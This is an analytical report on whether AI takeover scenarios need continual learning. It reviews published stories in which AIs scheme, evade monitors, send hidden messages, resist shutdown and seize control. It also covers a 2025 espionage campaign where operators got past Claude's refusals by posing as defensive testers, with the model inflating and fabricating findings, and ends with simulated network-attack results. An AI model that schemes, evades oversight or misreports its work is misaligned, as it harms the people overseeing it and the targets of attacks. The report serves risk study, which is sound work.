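# Which parts of continual learning dangerous autonomous AI scenarios require

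## What continual learning consists of and when a scenario requires it

Continual learning is lasting change in an AI system that comes from its experience in use and leaves its existing abilities intact. People learn this way all their lives. A cook who learns a new dish in March can still make it in June, along with the dishes they already knew. Today's commercial AI models mostly cannot learn this way because of how companies make them.

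Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes two phases for an AI model, training and execution. During training, a developer feeds text and practice tasks to a neural network and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine what it can do. The adjusting stops when the developer releases the model, and a model whose weights do not change after release is called frozen. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 news explainer from Transformer, points out that users do not change the model's weights by telling it that it did a good job.

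A model with frozen weights can still learn temporarily from the text in its context window, which is the stretch of text it takes in at once. This is called in-context learning. The window includes what the user and the model have written, and the model's next output depends on all of it. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, gave an example in a June 2025 essay. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, its suggestions for the next one could be good. The model lost its grasp of his style when the session, one continuous run of the model, ended. The next session starts from nothing unless a person or program has saved the text elsewhere.

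In August 2024 the University of Bath said, in announcing new research, that large language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills on their own or develop complex reasoning (SciTechDaily, *New Research Debunks AI Doomsday Myths*, 2024). The claim about reasoning has not held up well. Ten months later Patel, who was not a promoter of current models, examined the reasoning traces of o3 and Gemini 2.5 and concluded that the models really were reasoning. The claim about learning has held up better.

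The argument is roughly that a hostile project large enough to count as a catastrophe would take weeks or months and run into problems nobody planned for, such as a changed password, an accomplice who backs out, or a defender who notices. The AI would have to learn from these problems to get past them. A frozen model loses what it has learned whenever a session ends, so it cannot complete the project on its own.

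A contributor to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, made a similar argument. The contributor argued that an entity that wants to annihilate humanity needs a plan with sub-goals and has to know when it has reached each one, so it must be able to decide what is true, which language models cannot do. Both arguments name an ability, make danger depend on it, and observe that the models lack it. The claim that danger depends on the ability deserves at least as much suspicion as the claim that models lack it. If a sub-goal is to log in to a server, for example, the server either lets the agent in or doesn't, so something outside the model settles whether the agent has reached the sub-goal. A commenter on *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for a specific capability that is "minimally necessary" for machines to cause takeover or extinction.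 It is worth asking whether continual learning is such a capability, once it is clear what continual learning includes.

### A definition, and five places to keep a change

Under a suitable definition that AI safety researchers proposed in 2026, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, while people are using it. Whether an agent meets this definition is nearly a yes-or-no question, but how effectively it learns is a matter of degree. Effectiveness depends on whether the updates are constant, whether the agent efficiently gains useful knowledge and abilities from them, and whether it avoids catastrophic forgetting. Persistence also varies by degree. A lesson has to last only as long as it is useful, so a three-month session would be enough for a three-month project.

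In a reply to Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that people were clearly more efficient learners than models in 2025. He thought models learned less from each experience and were worse at judging whether they had done something well. He considered both to be differences of degree, and thought both were shrinking.

Catastrophic forgetting can occur because a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. When a developer trains it on task A and then on task B, the adjustments for B can overwrite values that A relied on, and performance on A collapses. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, but there is disagreement about how bad it is in today's large ones. Transformer reports that it has become no less inevitable, and that some evidence suggests larger language models forget more. *What are the real problems of continual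 learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, argues that learning one task interferes less with others in wider networks, partly because the adjustments for different tasks overlap less. It adds that developers already put language models through a series of very different training stages, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. That argument is hard to dismiss, but developers choose and blend the data for those stages with care, and an agent that updates on whatever its users send it has no such protection.

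A model can forget without any change to its weights. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington and colleagues (2026) took a small open model, Qwen3-8B, through three unrelated subjects in a fixed order, first using software tools, then finance questions, then biology. They tested it on all three throughout. They measured forgetting by backward transfer, which is the final accuracy on a subject minus the accuracy right after that subject's stage, averaged over the earlier subjects. A negative number means forgetting. One of their eight methods, GEPA, rewrites the model's standing instructions and leaves the weights alone. It raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain was lost after the biology stage. SDFT, which changes the weights but pulls the model towards its earlier behaviour, was the only method to finish with all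 three subjects at or above their starting level.

Harrington and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, in which a model should forget something. They used changes between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia to check whether a method could replace outdated facts and leave the rest alone. Methods like SDFT struggled, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a reward) adapted best, though it was sensitive to noise in the reward. They concluded that continual learning involves more than one capability, so an agent may be good at one part of it and bad at another.

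An update also has to sit somewhere, and an agent built on a language model has five places for it:

- The weights. A developer can add a thin layer of new, trainable weights on top of the frozen ones and train only that layer on the agent's recent work.
- The context window. A program can paste transcripts of yesterday's attempts in front of today's task.
- Memory banks. Anthropic's Claude stores information about a user's chats in a separate database and consults it later.
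- The scaffold, the program around a model that calls it, gives it tools and manages its notes. An agent that keeps submitting broken code might rewrite this program so that it always runs the tests first.
- Tools. An agent might write a small converter for bank statements and keep it for next month.

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort the mechanisms of continual learning by what changes and how long the change lasts. In-context learning ends with the session. Storage-based learning carries over through an external store while the weights stay fixed. Parameter-based learning changes the weights or the architecture of the agent. They write *z* for the whole internal state of a system at a given moment, and treat its output for an input *x* as a draw from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). They call a system frozen only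 if it has none of the three mechanisms, so that *z* stays at its starting value. This report uses the term more loosely, for any model whose weights are fixed. A model that is frozen in this looser sense but keeps a notes file has the same weights in June as in March, yet it can answer the same question differently because *z* includes the notes.

How hard a change is to undo depends largely on where it is stored. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts a harmful document, which an operator can delete, with a harmful pattern in the weights, which nobody knows how to remove reliably. For similar reasons, *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends that operators put new facts into external memory first and move only stable patterns into the weights, slowly and with tests. But where a change is stored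 does not determine what it can be used for. A notes file can hold a password, a map of an office or a lesson about bargaining, and a hostile project would use each of these very differently.

### Four components

Durable memory is a record that outlasts a session and that its owner can read again later. For example, a new buyer at a small firm might keep a diary of who quoted which price and who promised a discount, with each working day being a session. Persistent knowledge is a working understanding of a particular environment that one keeps and applies without consulting a record. After some months, the buyer knows that invoices above a certain sum get stuck on one particular desk, and she avoids that desk without looking anything up.

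Skill acquisition means learning, through experience on the job, to do something that a person could not do at the start or a model could not do at release. For example, an employee who could not negotiate when she was hired may be able to after thirty bad deals. Adaptation to opponents means changing methods in response to people or systems that are changing theirs to stop you. Suppose a buyer at a competing firm begins to outbid the employee. She changes the timing of her offers, he notices and changes his, and she starts to go through a different supplier.

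A person can have some of these things without the others. If someone steals her diary, she loses her record of last spring's prices, but she still knows the office and can still bargain. If she moves to another company, her knowledge of the old office is no longer useful, but her bargaining skill is. A colleague who has worked in the building for twenty years knows the office thoroughly but overpays every time. And a good negotiator can keep losing to the rival if she uses the same tactics on him that work on everyone else.

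AI systems can also have some parts of continual learning without the others, most commonly memory alone. Transformer compares a chatbot with stored notes to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Patel had a more practical example from working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After they made a hard-earned improvement to a program, the tool would compress the session into a summary, then often reverse the improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

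Knowledge can exist without a record, too. When Harrington and colleagues trained their model on question-and-answer pairs about changed facts, a correct new answer came from the weights, with no note for the model to consult. A company could do the same with the layout of its own computer network. Skill without the other three is roughly what their finance stage produced: better answers to a kind of question, no diary, no familiarity with any particular office, no rival. (Only roughly, since the researchers supplied the lessons, and skill acquisition in the sense used here has to come out of use.)

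A frozen model without notes can still adapt within a single session. If an administrator blocks its first way into a system, it can try a second, and then a third if that is blocked too, using only techniques it had at release. The administrator has to respond to changing attacks even though the model has not changed in any lasting way. Experience may also change an agent's goals, which is a separate matter from whether it can carry out a plan.

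### The removal test

To test whether a scenario requires a component, we first list the steps the AI has to complete and define success. We then remove the component and leave the rest of the scenario unchanged, including the tools, money, human helpers and number of copies of the model. The scenario requires the component if nothing else in it can do the missing work well enough for the AI to succeed.

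Suppose that an AI agent has the buyer's job and tries to divert the firm's payments over half a year. It has to keep track of which invoices it faked, so it needs a notes file unless an accomplice in the accounts department tells it every morning where things stand. If the accomplice can do this, durable memory is replaceable. Persistent knowledge of the office is merely helpful if the scheme still makes money without it, even though some payments bounce and nothing makes up for them. Skill acquisition is irrelevant if the model could already forge an invoice at release, because the scheme never uses it. Now suppose that the auditors change their controls every month based on what they find, and that neither the accomplice nor anyone else can work out a response. Adaptation to opponents is then required, because without it the scheme stops at the first change of controls.

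The test is easy to misuse. Any component becomes replaceable if the substitute can be an endless session or an accomplice who knows everything, so the substitute has to be part of the scenario or easily available in it. Components can also substitute for each other. If the agent could rely on either its notes or its knowledge of the office, removing one at a time makes both look unnecessary, even though the scheme fails when both are removed. Anyone applying the test therefore has to name the substitute and, if it is one of the four components, remove it too.

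How well a substitute works is partly an empirical question. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to a removal test on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model was given 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a file system, a simulated science lab and a financial database. Tasks within a setting shared a structure that a newcomer would have to discover. The researchers scored each task before the model could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. With nothing carried over, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. With its weights still frozen but transcripts of past attempts and their results in its context, it succeeded 49.4% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is training by trial and error on tasks whose results a program can check, on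 top of the transcripts raised the figure to 51.6%.

So most of the gain required no change to the weights. The model also looked things up less often when it had the transcripts, which suggests that they served as persistent knowledge. They did so imperfectly, because the model often skipped inspecting and checking the task in front of it. The weight updates helped restore the habit of inspecting and checking.

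Extending this result to a campaign of several months would be rash. Each setting had between 21 and 44 tasks, an automatic grader marked every attempt, and no adversary was involved. Over months, a context window would also fill up. Mirtaheri and colleagues themselves cite a comparison on an adversarial task in which weight updates did better than in-context learning. Harrington and colleagues found that methods that only rewrite the prompt were insufficient in most of their settings. In their tests with chains of actions, where each step changed the situation for the next, a written playbook and retrained weights both beat the untouched model at every chain length, though success still fell as the chains grew. Whether notes can replace learning seems to depend a good deal on the task, so it makes sense to assess each scenario separately.

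A component that is merely helpful can still be important. Suppose a project consists of ten such tasks in a row, each independent and with no retries. At a success rate of 28.8% per task, the chance of finishing is about four in a million. At 49.4%, it is about nine in ten thousand, some two hundred times higher. Nearly all of this difference disappears if the agent can retry failed steps as often as it likes without anyone noticing. Whether a component is required or merely helpful therefore depends in large part on what happens after a failure in the scenario.

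### What workers need and what a catastrophe needs

In a widely read essay on AI's lack of on-the-job learning, Patel argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise, and that models do not. He compared their situation to a saxophone school that sends each student away at the first mistake and gives the next one written instructions. However good the instructions get, nobody in that school will learn to play. He expected that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away.

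This claim is about employees, and some people dispute it even in that context. Greenblatt replied that something else was holding the models back on most useful tasks, and that in software engineering they were typically just bad agents or confused. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thought that models could still have a transformational impact even if they stayed at their current level without continual learning.

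Even if Patel is right about employees, it does not follow that a catastrophe needs continual learning. An employer pays for a whole job, whereas a harmful project may need only a few abilities that the model had at release. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* grants a similar point about research: a model may reach new results in a field even if a mathematician would learn that field more efficiently. Developers also train many skills into models before release. Patel's follow-up, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), describes companies that build practice environments for web browsing and financial modeling in Excel, and calls this pre-baking pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves. But a hostile project can use a skill trained before release as readily as one learned last week, although some skills may come only with practice.

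Tasks also differ in how often someone can fail and still succeed overall. A burglar who gets through one door in four can still get inside if the failed attempts don't wake anyone, whereas a video editor who gets only one job in four right will lose the position.

Language models have taken over a great deal of software work without learning on the job, but this doesn't show that a hostile project could manage without it too, because a catastrophe may require things that ordinary work does not. An employer opens a new session when the old one goes wrong, supplies the documents, corrects the model's mistakes and wants the work to succeed. A hostile agent may have to hide from the people around it, and once they find it they will revoke its access, close the gap it came through and watch for its habits. Few office jobs require much adaptation to opponents, so an agent that can't adapt to them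 could do the bookkeeping for years but fail as an intruder the first time someone blocked its access.

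## Published takeover scenarios and the learning they assume

Some people who worry about AI takeover have described how it might happen, in a few cases month by month. To do this, they had to decide what the AIs could remember, what they could learn along the way and how they would cope with resistance. Their scenarios are therefore useful for identifying assumptions about learning. They are much weaker as evidence about the world, because a writer who needs the AI to win can always have the defenders ignore what it is doing.

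A useful distinction between takeover scenarios is whether the agent changes as it works or its developer gathers practice tasks and records of past work, retrains the model and replaces the old version. Customers see the same result either way, an AI that is better in June than it was in March. The difference matters when an AI leaves its developer, because an escaped or stolen copy can take its weights and notes along but leaves the training operation behind.

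### A story built around continual learning

*A continual learning misalignment story* (2026) gives learning a larger role than the better-known scenarios do. It explores how continual learning might produce misalignment, meaning goals the developer did not intend. It was written in a day and comes with a warning that it is not an accurate forecast.

The story opens in May 2026 at a leading AI company whose models can finish software projects that take about two hours. They learn new facts in context but are bad at learning new skills. In January 2027 the company's researchers begin work on "self-directed learning". An AI attempts a task, scores the parts of its own reasoning and output, and changes its weights to get better at the steps that mattered most. The researchers hope this will be safer than ordinary training because they can read the reasoning behind the scores.

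At first the method works best on narrow tasks with checkable results, such as one particular kind of proof. By July 2028, the AIs succeed at 80% of tasks that would take a person a month. In the scenario, they need self-directed learning for this because such tasks often require long practice in a niche area. The new skills transfer poorly between models, though. When the company tries to merge its hardware specialist with its cybersecurity specialist, only shallow hardware skills carry over. Models can't efficiently combine what they have learned until January 2029, and even then they have to sync fairly often.

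The same learning changes the AIs' goals. In an early experiment, a model proves a conjecture, ignores the instruction to write up the result and starts on harder conjectures. Another model, assigned to allocate computing power, tries to get more for itself. By 2029 the AIs have also practised the scoring step and become good at writing scores that teach them what they want to learn without alarming the researchers. Their reluctance to behave badly has become a reluctance to do anything that would make people unhappy right away. They then practise persuasion, sending hidden messages to other copies and exploiting security holes.

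If we remove only self-directed learning, the AIs lose both their month-long projects and the process that warped their goals. The obvious substitute is ordinary reinforcement learning, which the company already does on a huge scale. The company could probably build practice tasks for an unfamiliar type of chip, but it would not knowingly build them for evading its own monitors. It might still teach evasion by accident if it rewarded reasoning that merely looked harmless. So the plot depends on skill acquisition more for concealment than for research.

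The scenario requires the AIs to be skilled at evasion but depends very little on their adapting to opponents, because the monitoring they face stays the same or becomes more lenient. In the early years, outside monitors catch the AIs' odd behaviour and the company rolls the models back. Later, only copies of the same AIs can follow the research well enough to monitor it, and they are biased towards helping each other.

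### Retraining every day at a fictional company

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* in 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through models called Agent-1 to Agent-5, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues development despite warnings, and nearly everyone dies in 2030.

In AI 2027, Agent-2 "never finishes learning" from January 2027. OpenBrain updates its weights every day, using data that the previous day's version produced. This is retraining by the developer, though it resembles continual learning. The model learns from a growing set of exercises that the company supplies, including video games, coding challenges and research tasks. By March, three data centers full of Agent-2 copies are producing training data and two more are updating the weights.

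In February Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, but the stolen copy no longer receives OpenBrain's daily updates. DeepCent, a rival company, has to do any further training itself, and it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power. An Agent-2 that escaped on its own would be in a worse position. OpenBrain's safety team finds that it could hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, but how well it would do "as weeks roll by is unknown and in doubt". Kokotajlo and colleagues do not explain this doubt, but the loss of daily updates would be a good reason for it.

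Two advances then produce Agent-3. One is iterated distillation and amplification. The company takes a model, *M*₀, and lets it think for longer, use tools or consult other copies. This system, Amp(*M*₀), gives better answers than *M*₀ does alone, but it is slower and uses more compute. The company then trains a new model, *M*₁, to reach the same answers quickly, and repeats the process with *M*₁. The training data comes from the AI's own work, as in the self-directed learning of the 2026 story, but here the developer runs the process.

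The other advance is in how models store memories. Earlier models keep notes in text, while Agent-3's long-term memory is a bundle of vectors, the long lists of numbers also used in its reasoning. Some memory banks last for a single task. All the agents that work for a company, or in one type of job, share other banks.

This shared memory seems to matter to the story. In June 2027 the human researchers keep suggesting ideas, and the AIs answer at once with a report that they tested the idea three weeks ago and it looked unpromising. Without durable memory, hundreds of thousands of copies would keep repeating each other's failed experiments. An archive of ordinary text reports would prevent that as well as vectors would, but vectors also keep the contents secret. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the AIs still thought in mostly faithful English, people would notice misalignment much more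 easily and the story would be more optimistic. Their point is about reasoning, but it seems to apply to memory too, since a monitor can find a plot in readable notes.

OpenBrain's safety team can also use Agent-3's memory to test its honesty. The team can ask Agent-3 to run an experiment, wipe the model's memory, and then request the same experiment under a different description. If the results differ, the team has reason to suspect that Agent-3 is subtly distorting its answers.

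Efficient learning arrives late in this scenario. AIs take over OpenBrain's coding in March 2027 and speed up its algorithmic progress tenfold by June. The gap between human and AI learning efficiency begins to close quickly only around September, and even then Agent-4 is about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the human brain. So the research boom produces the efficient learner, and removing efficient learning would leave the first half of the boom intact. (Whether real research can speed up that much without it is a separate question.)

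In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 secretly works against OpenBrain and gets caught, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and it carries on "more cautiously this time". Agent-4 does change its methods here because its opponents have noticed something. In-context learning would be enough for this, because Agent-4 changes its methods only once and could read the evidence against it in a memo and on the front page of the *New York Times*.

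Agent-5 comes closest to a full continual learner. Some 400,000 copies share a global memory bank, and the model teaches itself fields outside its specialty, AI research, from easily available materials until it surpasses the top human experts. Kokotajlo and colleagues nearly apply the removal test to part of this themselves, writing that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and persuasion as a typical corporate lobbyist. A model could have those skills at release, but it would still need to know what would worry this particular committee, which Agent-5 learns from the company's email and Slack messages.

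The political skills are therefore replaceable. Agent-5's skills in weapons and factory design are harder to do without, because the ending relies on them. But by mid-2028 it controls all of OpenBrain's computing power, so it could teach itself a field or train a successor that already knows the field, much as Agent-4 designed Agent-5. Once the AIs run the developer, there is little difference between learning on the job and developer retraining. An escaped copy on rented servers would not have the option of developer retraining.

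### Fast scenarios and what copies can replace

Other takeover scenarios assume fewer learning mechanisms. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), self-improvement loops at an AI developer produce an AI called U3. It pretends to cooperate and, once it is superintelligent, takes covert control of the company's infrastructure. U3 gains the ability to start its takeover through training at the developer.

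Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells the story of Sable, an AI that has long-term memory from the start. Sable first forms its plans during one long run on a very large number of chips, and a single long session can substitute for long-term memory during that time. Long-term memory matters more after Sable escapes and has to pursue its plans for months.

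Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) has almost no plot. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He argues that so many AIs could defeat humanity even if none of them was smarter than a person. The argument doesn't explicitly require the copies to learn, but it assumes they are "human-level", and human workers learn on the job. It therefore implicitly assumes continual learning if Patel is right that this ability is most of what makes people useful, but not if "human-level" means good at each task on the first day.

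Running many copies of a model can replace learning when a job splits into separate attempts. In *AI 2027*, defense officials value Agent-2 because thousands of copies can search for security holes at once, faster than defenders can respond. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of getting into a network and 5,000 copies try independently, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, without any of them learning anything. Full independence is unlikely, because copies of one frozen model share blind spots and may all fail for the same reason. Copies also help little with a job in which each step depends on the one before, such as winning an official's trust.

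A fast takeover needs about as much memory as a slow one, though it requires less adaptation to human opponents. Agent-4's copies think about 50 times as fast as people, so they do about a year of thinking each week. People have only a week to notice and respond to a year of scheming, so the AI has much less need to adapt to them. But the copies still have to keep track of a year's worth of plans and results, and an ordinary context window would fill up 50 times sooner than at human speed.

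### Slow scenarios and the people who hand over decisions

In slow scenarios, people give AI systems control because the systems seem to deserve it. Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes two versions. In the first, developers train systems to pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes, and society gradually loses its ability to steer its own course, even if no AI plots against it. In the second, training happens to favour systems that seek influence, and many of them fail together during a crisis, once people can no longer manage without them. In both versions the developers' training shapes the systems, and neither depends on what any one agent learns in use.

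*A continual learning misalignment story* ends similarly, though its AIs do plot. They push for a public release and design safeguards so good that the models refuse every dangerous request. Then they make themselves useful to politicians. When one politician's dog falls ill, the AI knows the cure. When another politician is close to divorce, the AI reminds the couple of what they loved about each other. Within months most politicians spend at least three hours a day with their AI advisers, and those who refuse run into scandals and lose allies. Eventually governments give the AIs control of their militaries.

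Very little of this requires skills beyond those of a good doctor or counsellor. It does require memory, since an adviser has to remember the marriage from one day to the next to be much comfort. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 quietly trades favours by telling one official what a certain senator is interested in, which requires a record that spans conversations with different people. Neither AI would have to build such a record in secret, because its users would want it to remember them and would probably pay extra for it.

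Handing over control also removes most of the AI's opponents, because by the time anyone in these stories has a strong reason to fight back, the AI runs the factories and the weapons. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, only the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, really understands Agent-5, and Agent-5 makes a deal with it instead of fighting it.

But slow scenarios may need continual learning for another reason: people have to want to hand over decisions. If Patel is right that AIs without on-the-job learning make poor employees, no ministry will let one run the budget, and the takeover will stall before any plot begins. The handover can go ahead without continual learning if Greenblatt is right that other things were holding the models back. In a slow scenario, the argument about whether AIs need continual learning to be useful therefore also bears on whether they need it to be dangerous. The two questions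 are easier to separate in a fast scenario, because the AI needs access to computers more than it needs the public's confidence.

### How typical these stories are

Six scenarios chosen for their fame or subject could easily be unrepresentative. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) offer a way to check in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*. The team, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They kept passages that explained in detail how an outcome came about and that fitted at least one of four published definitions, which left 40 scenarios. Of these, 12 described an outcome specific enough to estimate its economic cost.

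Of the six stories, only *AI 2027* is on Stix and colleagues' reading list. It is one of the 12 scenarios, and one of only four that end in human extinction. Stix and colleagues class the other eight as "bounded", meaning that people can contain the damage, perhaps at great cost. By that measure, takeover stories are at the extreme end of the literature. Extinction may even be over-represented among the 12 because, as they point out, it is unusually easy to price.

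Many of the bounded scenarios seem to need less learning than the takeover stories. In one, an email assistant makes people more anxious and distrustful over several years because its creators never measured how users felt, and a frozen model could have the same effect. In another, a military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, and this one bad decision is enough to start an arms race. Other scenarios involve more conflict. In one, a security system locks out its administrators, treats attempts to shut it down as threats and resists removal from firmware and backups. It responds to its opponents with the same few tactics each time, and a model could have all of them at release.

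The scenarios with long chains of steps look more like *AI 2027*. In one, an AI escapes from the data center that is training it, copies itself around the world, and manipulates several terrorist groups into making and releasing biological weapons together. The AI would have to keep track of what each group had agreed to do, which requires durable memory or a very long session.

The 12 scenarios in this check do not represent 12 independent opinions, because two works supply half of them. More importantly, Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment because its nature is so uncertain. That leaves out much of what Christiano describes, so their review provides little evidence about how typical the slow scenarios are.

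Stix and colleagues also found no agreement on which capabilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control. The capabilities they list from two leading policy documents include deception, persuasion, hacking and research ability. The one closest to continual learning is "autonomous self-replication and adaptation". They concentrate on what operators let a system do rather than on its capabilities. In a worked example where the operator can grant or withhold memory, they suggest limiting an email assistant to the current thread so that it can't leak the rest of the inbox.

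### The components, story by story

The table shows the result of the removal test for each story. "Open" means the plot outline does not determine the result.

| Scenario | Durable memory | Persistent knowledge | Skill acquisition | Adaptation to opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Required, though text would do | Replaced by company records and shared memory | Replaced by retraining, later by building successors | Helpful once, after Agent-4 gets caught |
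| *A continual learning misalignment story* | Required for advising politicians | Helpful | Required, above all for concealment | Barely used |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (Sable) | Required after the escape | Replaced by memory | Helpful | Barely used while the escape is secret |
| Clymer | Open | Open | Replaced by training at the developer | Open |
| Karnofsky | Part of "human-level" | Part of "human-level" | Part of "human-level" | Partly replaced by numbers |
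| Christiano | Not used | Not used | Replaced by retraining | Not used |

Every story that follows scheming AIs over months requires durable memory, although a plain archive would usually be enough. The AIs could do without persistent knowledge only because they have records to consult. With neither, Agent-5 could not manage its committee. Only one story requires skill acquisition, and its author set out to write about that subject. In the others, retraining takes the place of skill acquisition, which works for an AI that stays with its developer but not for one that has left.

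Adapting to opponents is at most helpful in these scenarios, but this is the least reliable result because the human defenders in *AI 2027* and the 2026 story give up early or never really try. If two members of OpenBrain's committee had voted the other way, Agent-4 would have faced people who were trying to stop it. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a second ending that branches off at that vote, in which humans stay in control.

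## The 2025 espionage campaign and a simulated network attack

The spies who used Anthropic's Claude to break into computer networks in 2025 had a frozen model, so they had to build an external memory for it. Their campaign and the simulated attacks that the British government has run since give some idea of how far a frozen model can get in a long intrusion.

### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

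Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company infers this partly from the model's pace, which peaked at several requests per second, too fast for a person working by hand. In one typical sequence, the model spent 1 to 4 hours looking for a way into a system, and an operator then spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, the model worked through a database for 2 to 6 hours, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes approving what to steal.

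People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a network to breaking into it, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper, and which data to take and keep. The 80 to 90% figure measures effort, but a ten-minute decision can easily matter more than four hours of scanning. The figure is also Anthropic's own estimate, and the company could see only what the group did with Claude.

The model often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

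### What would have failed without records

Throughout the campaign, Claude kept files listing what it had found in each network, which passwords it had collected, what it had tried and how far it had got. The group's scaffold also tracked the stage of each attack and combined the results of many sessions. Work on a target could therefore stop and resume over several days without anyone having to reconstruct what had been done. The files also let one operator take over from another, and Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access to other teams.

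The first break-in probably didn't depend on these records. A few hours of work can fit in one session, and if the session ended too soon, the next one could study the network again, at the cost of some time and a greater risk of discovery. The later stages depended on them much more. A password that the model found on Monday is useless on Wednesday if nobody wrote it down. The scaffold also split each attack into small jobs for separate copies of the model, so without a common record nobody could have put the pieces together. (Memory shared among many agents played a larger part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.)

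The human operators could have kept notes themselves, as hackers did long before AI. For one or two targets, they could have briefed each new session on the progress so far. With about 30 targets, some with hundreds of services to track, they would have spent most of their time on record-keeping. The campaign would probably have shrunk to a few targets rather than failed outright.

A compromised network can also serve as a crude record of an earlier attack's progress. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made in a target system. But the later model has to notice that progress, which lasts only until the system's owner undoes it.

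Forgetting helped the attackers in one respect. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests and gave each copy a task that looked legitimate by itself. A copy that remembered the whole campaign would have had more reason to refuse. The group therefore needed the scaffold to keep a record of the campaign that many of the sessions did not have. Forgetting helps in this way only when people are deceiving the model, because an AI with hostile goals of its own has no reason to hide the plan from itself.

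### A simulated attack with 32 steps

People stepped in at every turning point in the GTG-1002 campaign, so it provides little evidence of how far a model would get by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tried to measure this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. A model has to complete 32 steps in sequence, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in.

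AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first completions of the simulated attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a month later, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete a second range, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the later models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing all 32 steps on average.

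Over 32 steps, a small gain in the reliability of each step makes a large difference to the completion rate. If every step has the same chance *p* of success and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is *p*³². A completion rate of 30% corresponds to a *p* of about 96.3%, and a rate of 60% to about 98.4%. These assumptions are too simple. Under them, a model with a 30% completion rate would average about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22, so its failures probably came disproportionately late in the chain.

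They may have come late because a model lacked the skill for one particularly hard step, or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that the results can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because better notes would help a model that loses track much more than one that lacks the skill.

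The improvement from 3 to 6 completions came from a newer version of the model, not from practice on the range, so the developer's further training produced a gain that would otherwise have required skill acquisition.

The models also got further with a larger computing budget. They were still making progress at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write), and AISI expected more progress beyond it. An attempt of that size cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Some of the benefit presumably came from trying again after a failure, which is easy on the range because setting off an alarm carries no penalty.

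No model can keep the whole of such a long attempt in its context. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a set of runs on this range used context compaction, in which a summary replaces older text so the model can continue. Past a certain length, the model therefore relies on a series of notes about its earlier work, which can lose important details, as happened in Patel's coding sessions.

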